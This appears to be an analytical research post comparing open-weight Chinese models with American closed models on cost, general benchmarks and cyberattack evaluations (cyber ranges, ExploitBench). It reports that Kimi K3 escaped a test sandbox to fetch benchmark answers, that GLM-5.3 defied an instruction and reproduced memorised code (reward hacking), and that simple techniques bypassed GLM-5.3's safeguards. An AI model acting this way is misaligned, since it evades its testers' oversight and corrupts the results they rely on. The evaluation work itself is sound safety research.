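CAISI's cost comparisons reversed in seven months. In September 2025, it found that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek V3.1 for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the American model as OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. In May 2026, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than its American counterpart, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI published no cost comparison for Kimi K2 Thinking or GLM-5.2.

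For V4 Pro, CAISI started from the developers' listed prices and the number of tokens each model used. V4 Pro's fresh input costs more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 mini's ($1.74 versus $0.75 per million tokens), but its output is cheaper ($3.48 versus $4.50). Input already processed and stored by the service costs about a fifth as much with V4 Pro as with GPT-5.4 mini. This lower price matters for agents because they process their history again at every step.

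CAISI's cost comparison used only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini, because it excluded any that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. This is a reasonable way to find the cheapest American substitute for V4 Pro, but it doesn't show how much a company now paying for a top American model would save by switching. That saving could be very large. Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026) reported that an amount of output costing $25 from Anthropic's Opus 4.8 cost about 28 cents from DeepSeek's smaller V4 Flash.

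CAISI's cost comparison has two other gaps. CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved, so it ignored the cost of each model's failures. It also left out PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, two of V4 Pro's weakest benchmarks, for technical reasons. If V4 Pro used many tokens on PortBench tasks it never finished, the comparison would not show it.

Cost results also go out of date faster than capability results. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model for bulk work, by 80% at the end of July 2026, three weeks after launching it. A company that self-hosts V4 Pro pays for hardware instead of tokens, so neither of CAISI's comparisons applies to that company.

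### The dispute over DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI contrasted the 8-month lag it measured for DeepSeek's V4 Pro with DeepSeek's own data. It said that on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about 2 months old.

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), estimates that the model trails the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months", not 2. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, quoted a longer passage from the report that links this estimate to standard reasoning benchmarks, on which V4 Pro beat GPT-5.2 but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4. In DeepSeek's internal tests of agent work, V4 Pro came close to Opus 4.5, which was 5 months old. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* repeated the company's estimate but added that the gap felt larger. The disagreement is therefore between estimates of 3 to 6 months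 and 8 months.

CAISI attributes the difference mainly to its use of held-out benchmarks, whose questions are private. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, a problem called contamination. Even without contamination, a developer can keep adjusting a model until it does well on a familiar test. V4 Pro's software results fit this explanation. It trailed Opus 4.6 by 5 points on the public SWE-bench Verified and by 16 on the private PortBench. However, the two tests involve different tasks, and PortBench may simply be harder.

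Only two of CAISI's nine benchmarks, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, were held out. V4 Pro was also far behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a hacking test that CAISI built from challenges on a university's training site and later described as public. Memorising answers to those challenges would have raised V4 Pro's score, so contamination can't explain that gap. The gap looks like a real weakness, although CAISI ran only some of the challenges and estimated the full score from them.

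Nobody outside CAISI can check PortBench, which CAISI promised in May to describe in detail later. Outsiders can partly check ARC-AGI-2, because the ARC Prize Foundation, which owns the test, publishes its own results. A reader commenting on *How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the team behind the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, pointed out that CAISI's scores for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 were both about 6 points below the official ones. CAISI averages the results differently, which may account for the discrepancy. The discrepancy did not inflate the American models' scores. V4 Pro had no official score to compare.

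The WeirdML team's analysis is the best independent evidence on held-out tests. The team set score thresholds on 17 benchmarks, usually every 5%, and measured how long after the first closed model the first open-weight model reached each one. The gap was 8 to 10 months on the eight private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on the nine public ones. CAISI's figure matches the range for private benchmarks, and DeepSeek's roughly matches the range for public ones.

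That evidence also has weaknesses. Private tests often run on third-party hosts, whose faults can make an open-weight model look worse, though this doesn't affect CAISI's self-hosted test. The analysis's three reasoning benchmarks are all private, so the type of task may explain some of the difference. Private questions can also leak to American companies. The ARC questions pass through those companies' servers whenever someone tests a closed model, and OpenAI has had access to some of FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark. Such leaks would make the measured gap too large.

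Even so, I would not dismiss CAISI's result because PortBench is secret. Other people's private tests point the same way.

The objection to the weighting is stronger. Of the nine benchmarks used to test V4 Pro, ARC-AGI-2 was the only one in abstract reasoning and CTF-Archive-Diamond the only one in hacking, so each carried a fifth of the weight. PortBench carried another tenth, so half the weight rested on the three tests where V4 Pro did worst. On the other six, V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 four times, trailed it by a point on GPQA-Diamond and lost clearly only on SWE-bench Verified. Those six alone would have placed V4 Pro close to Opus 4.6, or between 2 and 3 months behind.

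It is reasonable to give the hard tests more weight because they provide more information about a model's ability. In the item response model, the information from a task is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a task the model solves half the time and 0.04 for one it solves 96% of the time. All the models in the table scored above 90% in mathematics, so those three benchmarks could hardly have revealed a gap if there was one. The hard tests show that V4 Pro was behind, but the figure of 8 months depends on how much abstract puzzles and hacking should count towards general ability, and there is no single correct weighting.

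CAISI replies that it committed to its benchmark suite in advance and did not pick benchmarks by their results, though it cited no public record of the commitment. If that is true, it rules out the most obvious form of cherry-picking, but it doesn't show whether the suite was a sensible choice.

CAISI also gave every model the same token budget on agent tasks, such as one million weighted tokens per PortBench task. But V4 Pro's tokens are much cheaper than those of most American models at its level, so a user could run it for longer for the same money. CAISI did not test how many more tasks V4 Pro would solve with a larger token budget.

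### Independent indexes

Epoch AI's comparison by country gave a result close to CAISI's. It found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of 7 months between 2023 and early 2026, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

Epoch AI's comparison of open-weight and closed models gives a smaller average lag, 4 months between January and May 2026. Much of the difference comes from a lenient rule. Epoch recalculated its scores on many random resamples of the benchmark data, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model at least 5% of the time. When Epoch required the open-weight model's actual score to be higher, the average lag rose to 6 months. The same data also show an average gap of 8 points. Epoch estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, so that gap is equivalent to about 7 months.

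The index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models for business users, puts Chinese models much closer. scaling01 calculated that Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on that index at its announcement, compared with 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch's. Artificial Analysis sets the index's weights by hand and gives 58% of the total to agent tasks and short coding problems, and Moonshot's models are strong at both. On FrontierMath, however, Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was 7 months old. The Artificial Analysis figure is probably more useful to a company that wants a coding assistant, while Epoch's is the better guide to general ability.

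The indexes also show different trends. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out that CAISI's May chart showed the American lead growing, while Artificial Analysis showed it holding fairly steady. The WeirdML team found that the gap between open-weight and closed models had grown since DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, on both public and private benchmarks. Epoch's average gap rose only from 3 months to 4. The American lead probably grew between early 2025 and spring 2026, but how much depends heavily on the tests.

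Some summaries give the gap as a percentage rather than in months. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). A small percentage gap can still mean a long lag if scores are rising slowly or are close to the maximum.

More recent results on narrower tests are near the upper end of Epoch's range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about 7 months on a September 2026 test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture, and a lag of 6 to 7 months on hacking in October.

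All these figures compare models by release date, which Epoch warns may understate the gap because the leading American companies don't always release their best models. Anthropic's staff, for example, gained access to a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company launched it.

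## Simulated cyberattacks and exploit development

CAISI found that hacking was one of the subjects in which DeepSeek V4 Pro was furthest behind the American models. A lag measured in months also has its clearest practical use in this area. Filters and account bans can't stop people from misusing a downloaded model, so UK AISI treats the lag as time to prepare. A hospital's IT staff, for example, can use those months to fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model able to exploit them.

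### Three kinds of test

The simplest tests are short tasks that each need one skill, such as working out what a program does without its source code. UK AISI has 96 of these tasks and used 70 of them in July 2026 to compare the results with older ones. It sorts the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen of the 70 suit a technical non-expert such as a data analyst, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with 3 to 10 years' experience, and 8 an expert with more than 10. Each model got five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

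UK AISI uses simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether a model can carry out a long plan, which short tasks don't show. Its best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to steal data from a protected database. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones and explains that the scaffold condenses earlier history during long runs. The usual limit is 100 million tokens per run, and the score is the number of steps completed.

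The third test covers exploits, which are pieces of code that use a flaw in a program to take control of it. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) collects 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The model receives a description of each flaw and the official fix, much like an attacker who reads about a security update before everyone has installed it. The test doesn't measure whether a model can find new flaws.

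Lee and Brumley give partial credit for 16 achievements on five levels, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. A program checks each achievement, using random values for the harder ones so that a model cannot pass by printing the expected answer. Each attempt ends after 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking plus one tool call. A limit on money or time would have penalised expensive or slow models.

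### GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro

UK AISI published its first comparison of open-weight and closed models in July 2026. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

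The new estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits V4 Pro. On The Last Ones, V4 Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking, so V4 Pro was more than seven months behind the leaders on that test.

It is also uncertain how much the lag has shrunk. The estimate of 6 to 10 months comes from internal tests, and UK AISI's post doesn't include the scores or the models' names. The old and new ranges overlap, and the new one is based on two models.

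The study's best-supported results are those on the short tasks, where each model made 350 attempts. UK AISI also repeated the comparison with all 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed ones. The claim that GLM-5.2 kept up at every level of difficulty has the weakest support. There were only eight expert tasks, so solving one more or one fewer would change the score at that level by 12.5 percentage points.

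UK AISI has less confidence in its range results because it has few ranges and can't always tell why a model gets stuck. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 of The Last Ones with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, and then stalled. It may have lacked the skill for the next step, or it may have lost track of a long plan, a problem that a user might be able to fix with a better scaffold.

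The open-weight models were much cheaper to run. At list prices, a full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either version of Opus, nearly twice as much as with GLM-5.2 and about 70 times as much as with V4 Pro. On short tasks that both models in a comparison always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4 Pro.

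Getting seventy runs for the price of one helps an attacker only if the model sometimes succeeds, and UK AISI reported no complete attack by V4 Pro on The Last Ones.

### Kimi K3

Later in July, UK AISI and CAISI ran Moonshot's Kimi K3 on The Last Ones and ExploitBench. They tested the American models with system-level safeguards switched off. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks, so refusals are unlikely to explain its lower scores.

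The table shows the results on The Last Ones. The first two rows come from UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April, and the rest come from the joint test.

| Model | Released | Average steps completed (of 32) | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | Apr 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
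| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 11 | None reported |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Leading American models | Not named | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3 got one step further than Opus 4.6, which was five months older. That gap fits UK AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months. Judged by complete attacks, Kimi K3 was only three months behind Mythos Preview, the first model to finish the range, but that comparison depends on a single successful run.

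Ten runs per model are too few for precise comparisons. Suppose that Kimi K3 and the American model with six successes were equally good. They had seven successes between them in 20 runs, and there are 77,520 ways to distribute seven successes among 20 runs. In 2,220 of those, Kimi K3 gets at most one. Doubling the result to allow for an equally lopsided split in the other direction gives

p = 2 × 2,220 / 77,520 ≈ 0.06.

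Two equally good models would therefore produce a split this uneven about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance. Against the model with seven successes, the figure is 2%. Against the two American models combined, which succeeded in 13 of 20 runs, it is below 1%, but this slightly overstates the certainty because those two were the best of a larger group. Kimi K3 was probably less reliable than the leaders, but its true success rate could be anywhere from almost zero to more than 40%.

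The American results are just as noisy. Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs. That is twice as many as the first version, but two equally good models would show a gap that large more than a third of the time. The published count for GPT-5.5 has also changed, from two successes in ten in Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) to three in the later *How Claude Mythos And GPT-5.5 Quietly Rewrote The Math On Cyber Defense*.

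ExploitBench is much stronger evidence of a gap. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Kimi K3 never reached the top level, at which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the leading models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. If the models were equally good, a 20-to-0 split would occur by chance less than once in a million times.

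Kimi K3's 32% therefore consists entirely of partial credit, and the overall scores understate how much more useful the American models would be to someone trying to take over a computer. Yet Kimi K3's result would have been ordinary for a publicly available model two months earlier. Of the eight public models that Lee and Brumley tested in May, only GPT-5.5 reached the top level, and only for one flaw. Mythos Preview, which was not public then, reached it for 18 flaws.

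Kimi K3's overall hacking score on CAISI's item response scale was based on ExploitBench alone. If the model is better at moving through a network than at attacking a browser, that score is too low, and a wider margin of error can't correct for the untested skills.

Irregular ranked the models in the same order using different tests. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve a challenge in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of multi-stage attacks, whereas GLM-5.2 had solved none. Closed models first solved challenges in the set in early 2026, so open-weight models lagged by about half a year at most on this measure. Kimi K3 also made progress in FrontierCyber, Irregular's search for unknown flaws, but had no confirmed success.

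Irregular thinks the best closed models are ahead mainly because they are more reliable over long tasks, and less because they have more security knowledge. If that is right, GLM-5.2 may have stalled on The Last Ones because it became less reliable as the task went on. However, Irregular published neither the number of runs nor the token budgets, so it is unclear how many attempts Kimi K3 needed to succeed.

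### Kimi K3.1 Pro on better-defended networks

On 8 December 2026, UK AISI reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro performed comparably to Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger security. It was the first open-weight model to reach that level. Each run had a budget of 200 million tokens. The table summarises Faisal's detailed results.

| Range | What the model faced | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 |
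|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life (23 steps) | Started inside a small company network with antivirus software on every machine | 3 of 10 complete, average step 20 | 2 of 10 complete, average step 19 |
| Doing Life Advanced (23 steps) | Started outside the network, with no passwords and one deliberately vulnerable website to attack | 1 of 10 complete | None complete, best run reached step 21 |
| Zero Energy | A well-secured network with no planted way in | 0 of 12 complete | 0 of 12 complete |

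UK AISI acknowledges that so few runs can't rule out modest differences. They could easily miss large ones too. If one model completed a range 60% of the time and the other 20%, ten runs each would show a statistically significant difference only about a quarter of the time. The average number of steps completed is better evidence that the models are close, because it also counts the incomplete runs. Zero Energy doesn't help compare the models, since both failed every time.

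Both models used the same scaffold and had no internet access. Blocking it was sensible because Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). UK AISI tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards switched off and Kimi K3.1 Pro as released. If it accessed Kimi K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's own API, aids like the Enforcer may have helped the model.

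Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro about four and a half months after Mythos 5, so UK AISI concluded that the lag had "broadly held". The weights followed 12 days later, so the lag was almost five months for anyone who wants to run the model privately. In July, UK AISI had warned that it couldn't use its estimate to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring. Kimi K3.1 Pro's performance suggests that they can, after a similar lag.

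The newest closed models are again far ahead of open-weight models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra completed Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every completed run. UK AISI expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models during 2027.

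Each successful run by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42 in API fees. An attacker would also pay for failed runs. If those cost the same, each success would cost about $140 in total on Doing Life and $420 on the harder version. The totals may be higher, because a failed run can use up the whole token budget. Both are far less than a criminal could demand in ransom from a company.

Real networks are harder to attack than these ranges. The Last Ones has no defenders or defensive software, and models aren't penalised for triggering alerts. The December ranges added defences such as antivirus software, but still had nobody watching the network and no penalty for alerts. An attack that a security team would notice and stop within minutes can therefore count as a success. This affects the estimated lag behind closed models less, because those models had the same advantage. The estimate could still be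 wrong if some models are stealthier than others, which UK AISI didn't test.

### Token budgets and under-elicitation

UK AISI did not measure how much the lack of special tuning held back the open-weight models in its July tests, and the evidence on the size of the effect is mixed.

More tokens made no difference to the lag on the short tasks, but they matter more on the ranges. Mythos Preview was still making progress on The Last Ones when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. A token limit also doesn't account for differences in price between models. A full run with Opus 4.6 cost $85, which would have paid for about 185 million tokens with GLM-5.2. The extra tokens might or might not have taken GLM-5.2 past step 11.

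Changing the scaffold had only a small effect on ExploitBench results. GPT-5.5 completed its one exploit using OpenAI's own coding tool, and fell just short on the same flaw in the standard scaffold. Lee and Brumley also tried giving models advice during the task, which helped some and hurt others. They concluded that a lack of coaching was not what held the models back. Nearly all of these models were closed, though, and scaffolds have had larger effects on Kimi K2 Thinking's scores on coding benchmarks.

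A criminal group could spend months on elicitation that UK AISI skipped, such as trying different scaffolds or training a downloaded model further on hacking tasks. The lag is therefore probably somewhat shorter for skilled attackers than the published estimates.

### Moonshot's claim to have removed hacking data

Moonshot says it deliberately made Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking. The company wanted to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Moonshot removed security-related data from the model's training and kept general coding tasks.

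Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes how Moonshot measured the effect of removing security data from training. In Moonshot's private benchmark, models write exploits for recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. A version trained with the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81.0%. Removing the data thus doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. However, the version trained with the data had improved on Kimi K3's score of 33.3% by 57 points, and removing the data reduced that gain by only 9.5 points. Moonshot also reports that DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the tasks, more than the released model.

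The removal also came late in the model's development. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. Anything Kimi K3 had learned about hacking was presumably still in the weights when the extra post-training began. Maier adds that the skill came from broad coding data without anyone trying to teach it. Moonshot could hardly remove all of that data and still sell a good coding model.

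UK AISI's results don't contradict Moonshot, because a model can match Mythos 5 and still be worse at hacking than it would have been with the extra data. The two organisations also tested different skills. UK AISI's December ranges measured attacks on networks, not exploit development. The results support the claim that Kimi K3.1 Pro does not extend the absolute frontier, because OpenAI's models can complete a range that it can't. However, it is more capable than the models that anyone could previously download.

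Moonshot also said Kimi K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. That claim fits less well with UK AISI's results, since the model was level on its ranges with Mythos 5, which represented the closed frontier of June. Kimi K3.1 Pro may still be behind at writing exploits, which was the skill Moonshot measured.

Outsiders can download the released model from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page at Hugging Face and test it. They can't measure what the removal achieved without the version trained on the security data, which Moonshot has not published. The most direct test would be for Moonshot to lend that version to UK AISI or CAISI, which could run both versions on private tasks. They would need a lot of tasks. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 90.5% to 81.0%, each version needs about

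n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.905 × 0.095 + 0.81 × 0.19) / 0.095² ≈ 210 tasks.

ExploitBench's 41 flaws are too few, although using the same tasks for both versions would reduce the number somewhat.

Testers could check other parts of Moonshot's account without its help. Running Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on ExploitBench with identical settings would show whether exploit skills rose as sharply as Moonshot's benchmark suggests. Testers could also train the released model on public security material and see how quickly its scores rose. If a few days of training added 10 points, the removal would offer little protection against anyone with enough hardware to retrain a 2.8-trillion-parameter model.

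## GLM-5.3, one model measured by several testers

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is probably the best case so far for checking whether testers can repeat each other's results. Between August and October 2026, Z.ai and four outside organisations published measurements of the model's hacking ability. At least three of the five used ExploitBench, a set of 41 browser flaws, and their scores for the model ranged from 3.8% to about 61%.

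### The launch and the delayed weights

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, the company started from the same base model as GLM-5.2, so every improvement came from post-training. Axios reported that Z.ai had the model practise finding flaws in controlled environments. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai wanted the model to be able to find flaws but had not planned for it to get so much better at exploiting them.

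The card lists 84.5% on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 known flaws that the model has to trigger. That was the highest score on the card, ahead of two American models at 83.8% and 83.6%. But each score has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so a lead of less than one point could easily be luck. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) points out that the benchmark also provides little evidence of how well a model finds new flaws. When CyberGym's creators looked for unknown flaws, they got 759 crashes, and manual checks confirmed only nine as new vulnerabilities.

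GLM-5.3 was further behind at writing exploits. Z.ai reported 54.4% on ExploitBench, while the best two American models on the card scored 78.0% and 76.5%. On ExploitGym, a larger set of 869 exploit tasks, GLM-5.3 solved 105 with two hours per task and 130 with six. The card lists 216 at two hours and 293 at six for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the gap widened with more time.

Z.ai said it would work with its security partners to test and strengthen the model's safety controls during the two-week delay before releasing the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register for access to their strongest hacking models, and have set no end date for this requirement.

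It is unclear what the two weeks achieved. The ExploitBench score on the download page matches the launch-day score, so Z.ai either didn't retest the model after the safety work or didn't update the figure. Outside testers later got similar scores from the released weights, so the safety work can't have removed much of the model's skill. The safety work also didn't make the model refuse Irregular's simulated attacks.

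### The outside tests

CAISI published its results on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights were due. It rated GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model at hacking, according to Fasano and colleagues. The model scored about 9.8 out of 16, or 61%, on ExploitBench, counting the best of three attempts at each flaw. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in July, it self-hosted the model and used a simple scaffold adjusted to match ExploitBench's official one.

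Anthropic's study followed on 29 September. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3, like Anthropic's own Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits without human help. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%). The standard error of the difference is about 2.3 percentage points, so the results don't show which model is better. If several attempts targeted the same flaw, the comparison would be even less precise, because those attempts aren't independent.

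Fasano and colleagues also tested GLM-5.3's safeguards. In simulated misuse, simple techniques bypassed them 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

Irregular tested the officially released weights on CyScenarioBench, a private set of 13 scenarios based on real incidents. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Pogorelec reports that the model used one compromised application to reach internal services, found other routes through the network, controlled several machines at once, and wrote and repaired its own scripts to extract the data. GLM-5.3 was still behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

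"At least once" is a generous standard if the model had many attempts. A model that completes a scenario 10% of the time has a 65% chance of completing it at least once in ten runs. Irregular's result shows what GLM-5.3 can do, but readers can't judge how reliably it does it without knowing the number of runs.

Japan's AI Safety Institute published the most detailed account on 30 October. The institute gave GLM-5.3 one attempt at each ExploitBench flaw, with up to 300 exchanges per attempt, and compared it with GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. After a false start, GLM-5.3 scored 8.34 out of 16, compared with 5.22 for Opus 4.8 and 3.37 for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 reached the top level on eight flaws and could run arbitrary code on seven of them. Opus 4.8 reached the top level on one flaw and GLM-5.2 on none.

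The whole test of GLM-5.3 took about 74 hours of running time and cost an estimated $679 in usage fees, or about $17 per flaw, according to 日本時事新聞. GLM-5.3 used more tokens than the other two models to reach the lowest level, but its tokens are cheaper, so reaching that level cost $3.70 per flaw, compared with $7.26 for Opus 4.8.

The institute warned that it had tested the browser component on its own. A real browser has further protections, such as a sandbox that isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, and an exploit that succeeds in the test might not get past them.

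### Why the ExploitBench scores differ

The table shows the published ExploitBench scores for the two GLM models, as percentages of the 16 points available for each flaw.

| Tester | Date (2026) | Attempts counted | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 8 July | Not stated | 21.4% | Not tested |
| UK AISI and CAISI | 23 July | Not stated | 24% | Not tested |
| Z.ai | 14 August | Combined across three "revisions" | 24.4% | 54.4% |
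| CAISI | 17 September | Best of three | Not listed | About 61% |
| Japan's institute, original settings | October | One | 17.5% | 3.8% |
| Japan's institute, corrected settings | 30 October | One | 21.0% | 52.1% |

The 3.8% came from a faulty set-up. GLM-5.3 called the scoring tool only 19 times in the whole test, and not at all on 32 of the 41 flaws. ExploitBench gives no points for an exploit that the model doesn't submit.

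The institute changed three settings at once. It sent the model's earlier reasoning back with each new message, kept new reasoning in the conversation, and explicitly switched on thinking mode. Without the earlier reasoning, the conversation shows the model's commands and their results but not the plan behind them. After the changes, GLM-5.3 called the scoring tool 181 times and its score rose almost fourteenfold, while GLM-5.2's rose by only a fifth. The institute couldn't tell how much each change had contributed.

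Consulting Z.ai's documentation might have prevented the error. According to the GLM-5.3 card, the model's template keeps earlier reasoning unless the user changes a setting. In its July set-up for GLM-5.2, CAISI followed Z.ai's recommendation to preserve that reasoning.

The institute examined its logs after the new model unexpectedly did worse than the old one. Other organisations had already reported that GLM-5.3 was good at hacking, so a score of 3.8% looked wrong. If the fault had lowered the score by only 10 points, the result might have seemed plausible and gone unchecked. Testers who investigate only surprising scores will tend to publish results that agree with earlier ones, so that agreement is weaker evidence.

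The remaining scores for GLM-5.3 range from 52% to 61%, and the scoring rules could explain most of that difference. If a model earns a point with probability q on one attempt, its chance of earning it at least once in three independent attempts is

1 − (1 − q)³.

With three attempts, an achievement that the model manages one time in five would therefore count 49% of the time, and one that it manages nine times in ten would almost always count. The rule helps most with achievements that are possible but unreliable, which for GLM-5.3 probably include full exploits.

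CAISI counted the model's best attempt at each flaw. Z.ai combined everything the model achieved across three "revisions", a term its card doesn't define. If a revision is a separate attempt, Z.ai's rule is even more generous than CAISI's. A model that earned points for reading memory on one attempt and for writing to it on another would get credit for both under Z.ai's rule, but only for the better attempt under CAISI's.

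On that reading, Z.ai should have scored highest, but CAISI's score was about 7 points higher. Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which may have suited the task less well than CAISI's scaffold. Chance may also have contributed. There is no sign that Z.ai exaggerated its model's hacking ability compared with what outsiders found.

Both scoring rules are valid. The best of three attempts is the relevant score when an attacker can try again after a failure, while single-attempt results suit a hospital estimating how likely one attack is to succeed. Japan's 52.1% and CAISI's 61% can both be accurate, but the difference between them doesn't show how much better CAISI was at elicitation.

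### The two July scores for GLM-5.2

CAISI's report dated 8 July gave GLM-5.2 a figure of 21.4%, but the joint report by UK AISI and CAISI on 23 July gave 24%. Neither report explains the change. The earlier report includes Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so CAISI edited it after its stated date but left the 21.4% figure unchanged.

Chance could explain the 2.6-point gap between the two scores. CAISI gave its first score a standard error of 0.9 points. If the second had a similar error, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.3 points, half the gap, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 20.

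A change in the scoring rule seems more likely. Japan's corrected single-attempt score for GLM-5.2, 21.0%, is close to CAISI's first figure. CAISI used the best of three attempts for GLM-5.3 in September. If it had already adopted that rule for the joint report, GLM-5.2's score would have gone up without any change in the model. This is an inference that only CAISI can confirm.

Z.ai may also have drawn on the joint report for its comparisons. The report scored GLM-5.2 at 24% and Kimi K3 at 32%, and Z.ai's card lists 24.4% and 32.2%. The card describes an ExploitBench set-up only for GLM-5.3, so Z.ai may have taken the other models' scores from elsewhere. If so, its claim that GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score compares results from different scaffolds.

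The comparison with Opus 4.8 has a similar problem. The Japanese institute corrected its settings for the two GLM models but reused its earlier Opus 4.8 result of 32.6%. In July, CAISI had measured 38.1% for Opus 4.8 with system-level safeguards switched off. With CAISI's figure, GLM-5.3 would still be ahead, but by about 14 points instead of almost 20.

### Answers from memory

Irregular also tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that the testers had added to open-source programs. A model trained on the original program can recall its code and compare it with the altered version to find the changes. Irregular reviewed transcripts of successful runs with the help of an AI agent and found that recalled code had contributed to about 80% of them.

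The model broke no rules in those tests, but its score is hard to interpret. If, for example, it found 50 of 100 added flaws and remembered code contributed to 40 of those successes, it might have found as few as 10 without remembering that code. It might also have found nearly all 50, because in some runs the remembered code only supported a conclusion the model had already reached.

Comparing a program with a memorized version would be much less useful to a real attacker looking for unknown flaws. A flaw that has been in the program for years is also in the memorized version, so the comparison doesn't reveal it. A high score on finding added flaws may therefore overstate how dangerous the model is to existing software.

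In a separate test, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory. The model repeatedly reproduced memorized code word for word anyway and used it to reach correct answers. Irregular called this reward hacking, or getting the reward for a task while evading its intended rules. Z.ai had tried to prevent reward hacking during training, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so its efforts evidently didn't cover this case.

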